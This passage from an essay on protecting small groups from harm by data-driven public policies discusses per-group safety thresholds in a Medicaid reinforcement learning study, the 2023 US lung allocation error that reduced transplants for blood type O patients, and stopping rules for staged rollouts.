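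SNPL instead uses all the data to draw up a shortlist of policies, and adds random noise to the selection so that no single person's record has much influence on it. This lets the method test the shortlist on the same data with a modest correction. If no policy on the shortlist passes, SNPL returns the baseline policy. In repeated simulations based on the trial, SNPL found a policy it could certify up to 300 per cent more often than the alternatives did. That makes a veto for lack of evidence less common, although the evidence about a group of 200 people is still limited by the group's size.

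### Safety thresholds in a Medicaid programme

*Feasibility-Guided Fair Adaptive Offline Reinforcement Learning for Medicaid Population Health Management* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2025) sets a separate safety threshold for each group. It studies a programme for Medicaid patients with complex needs, in which care teams with limited staff decide each week whom to contact and how. The algorithm learns from past records to recommend one of nine actions, from doing nothing to a home visit.

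A model predicts the risk of an adverse event, such as an acute medical episode, from the patient's current situation. The algorithm then learns only from situations in which the predicted risk is below the threshold for the patient's group. One version sets the thresholds so that about 90 per cent of each group's situations count as safe. The other sets them as high as possible while keeping each group's rate of adverse events within two percentage points of the rate under a common threshold.

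With groups defined by race, the first version classed 87.5 to 88.1 per cent of each group's situations as safe, and adverse events occurred in 1.1 to 1.2 per cent of those. The second version classed over 99 per cent as safe, and adverse events occurred in 1.6 to 1.8 per cent of those. Its cap hardly restricted anything, because the two-point allowance was larger than the rate of roughly 1 per cent it was added to, so the cap permitted about 3 per cent.

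The study also shows how much less an agency can learn about small groups. In the estimates below, adverse events count as negative, so values closer to zero are better.

| Group | Patient histories | Estimated value | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 713 | −0.127 | −0.151 to −0.107 |
| Other | 647 | −0.206 | −0.235 to −0.180 |
| Black | 430 | −0.123 | −0.153 to −0.095 |
| Hispanic | 111 | −0.199 | −0.273 to −0.130 |
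| Asian | 99 | −0.156 | −0.224 to −0.103 |

The interval for Asian patients is nearly three times as wide as the one for White patients, about what the square-root rule predicts. Basu and colleagues found no significant difference, overall or in any racial group, between their method and a simpler one that imitates past decisions while giving some records more weight. This is weak evidence that the thresholds are harmless. Both methods mostly reproduce what care teams already did, and the researchers evaluated both on the same records, so similar results were likely.

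Groups with fewer than 200 records get the common threshold instead of separate protection, because a threshold of their own would be too unstable. Even with 200 records, the paper's formula guarantees with 95 per cent confidence only that a threshold meant to include 90 per cent of a group's situations will include about 80 per cent.

These thresholds limit the predicted risk in a patient's situation, whatever the care team does next. They are not a do-no-harm constraint, because they do not compare a group's outcomes with a baseline. A patient at high risk may be the one who most needs a visit. All seven researchers are affiliated with Waymark, the company whose records they used. They did not try the recommendations on patients.

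### Errors that more data cannot fix

More data reduces sampling error but does not correct an error in the causal model. In March 2023 the American transplant network, the OPTN, introduced a new points system for allocating lungs. Patients with blood type O can normally receive lungs only from type O donors, while patients of every blood type can receive type O lungs. A simulation predicted that the new system would increase transplants for type O patients. In the system's first three months, transplants for these patients fell from 308 to 276, while transplants for every other blood type rose.

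*Modify Lung Allocation by Blood Type* (Swanner, 2023) explains that the simulation let patients receive lungs from donors of any blood type, so many of the extra type O transplants it predicted were medically impossible. More runs would have made the predictions more precise without correcting this error. The error also did damage before the system began, because the network's lung committee decided against giving blood type more weight, fearing that type O patients would get too much priority.

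Statistical guarantees depend on assumptions of this kind too. The cap on individual harm in *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, for example, relies on the assumption that one person's treatment does not affect another's outcome. If the data come from ordinary records instead of a randomised experiment, the guarantee is only approximate, and the records must include everything relevant to who received treatment.

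Spillovers can make a loss at unfunded schools look like a benefit of funding. Suppose schools that receive funding hire calculus teachers away from equally large schools nearby. Examination-taking rises by three points at the funded schools and falls by three at the others. Comparing the two groups shows a gain of six points from funding, although the average across all the schools has not changed. Bynum and colleagues allow for students taking courses at nearby schools, but their model does not include a school losing a teacher to its neighbour.

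Records may also not show which group loses. If a recorded group contains 900 people who gain two points and 100 who lose ten, the group's average rises by 0.8 points. An agency can find the loss only if it has recorded what distinguishes those 100 people. As Bynum and colleagues point out, a survey that offers only two genders may miss the outcomes of people who identify with neither.

Finally, the measured outcome may be a poor proxy for benefit. The New York study measured whether students took a college entrance examination, but a policy could persuade more students in a group to take the examination without getting any more of them into college. A proxy can even make an improvement look like harm. If outreach leads members of a neglected group to seek hospital treatment they previously went without, recorded emergencies may rise although the group is better off.

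### Publishing, staging and stopping

An agency can at least publish each group's estimated change, its margin of error and the number of people behind it. For a group with 200 people under each policy, an estimated gain of one point has a 95 per cent interval from about −7.5 to +9.5. The agency could accurately describe that result as "no significant harm", but the group's members would not learn that a loss of seven points remained possible. If a group is too small to judge, the agency should list the effect on it as unknown rather than report the group as unharmed.

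An authority can also introduce the policy in stages. If it chooses at random which schools go first, the remaining schools show what would have happened without the policy over the same period, and fewer people bear any unexpected loss. To limit spillovers, it can assign whole neighbourhoods instead of single schools, although this leaves fewer independent units to compare. Staging delays the benefit for the later schools, so it is easiest to justify when the policy's predicted effects are uncertain.

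Before the first stage, the authority should write a stopping rule that says which outcomes it will check, when, and what result will halt the policy. Without one, officials who favour the policy can always ask for another term's data. The rule has to allow for repeated checks, because each one adds a chance of a false alarm. If the authority checks each group four times and allows a 1.25 per cent chance of a false alarm each time, the total chance for that group is at most 5 per cent. But with 200 people under each policy by the last check, the rule would then halt the policy only if the estimated fall reached 9.7 points.

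A weaker signal could trigger a review instead. If the authority reviewed any group whose estimated fall exceeded 3.6 points, it would catch a true five-point loss in a group of that size about 62 per cent of the time. It would also review a harmless policy one time in five. With seven such groups, the chance of at least one needless review at that check would be 79 per cent, so reviews have to take little effort. Reviewers would look for a mechanism that could explain the fall.

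The transplant network did something close to this with lungs. The fall from 308 transplants to 276 was not conclusive, because two such counts can easily differ by 32 by chance, and a strict rule based on the counts alone would not have stopped the policy. But the committee had planned to monitor results by blood type and looked further. Type O patients' share of transplants had dropped from 45.8 to 35.4 per cent, although they still made up about half of the waiting list. The likely cause was that the share of type O lungs going to type O patients had dropped from 86.3 to 67.5 per cent. The title of OPTN's *Early Lung Monitoring Report Shows Increase in Transplants* mentions the rise in the total but not the loss for type O patients.

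The network raised type O patients' points for blood type from 0.455 to 5 out of 100 in September 2023, less than seven months after the system began. In *Impact of the lung allocation system score modification by blood type*, Lyden, Valapour and colleagues (2025) estimate that type O patients' transplant rate rose by 29 per cent after the change (95 per cent interval: 13 to 47). They found no significant change for any other blood type.

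They also estimated what would have happened if the network had used the corrected points from the start, with the same total number of transplants. Type O patients would have received about 58 more transplants and type A patients about 48 fewer. Between four and five fewer type O patients would have died, and about four more type A patients. Correcting the points therefore probably deprived type A patients of transplants they would have received under the faulty rule, even though the change in their transplant rate was too small to detect.
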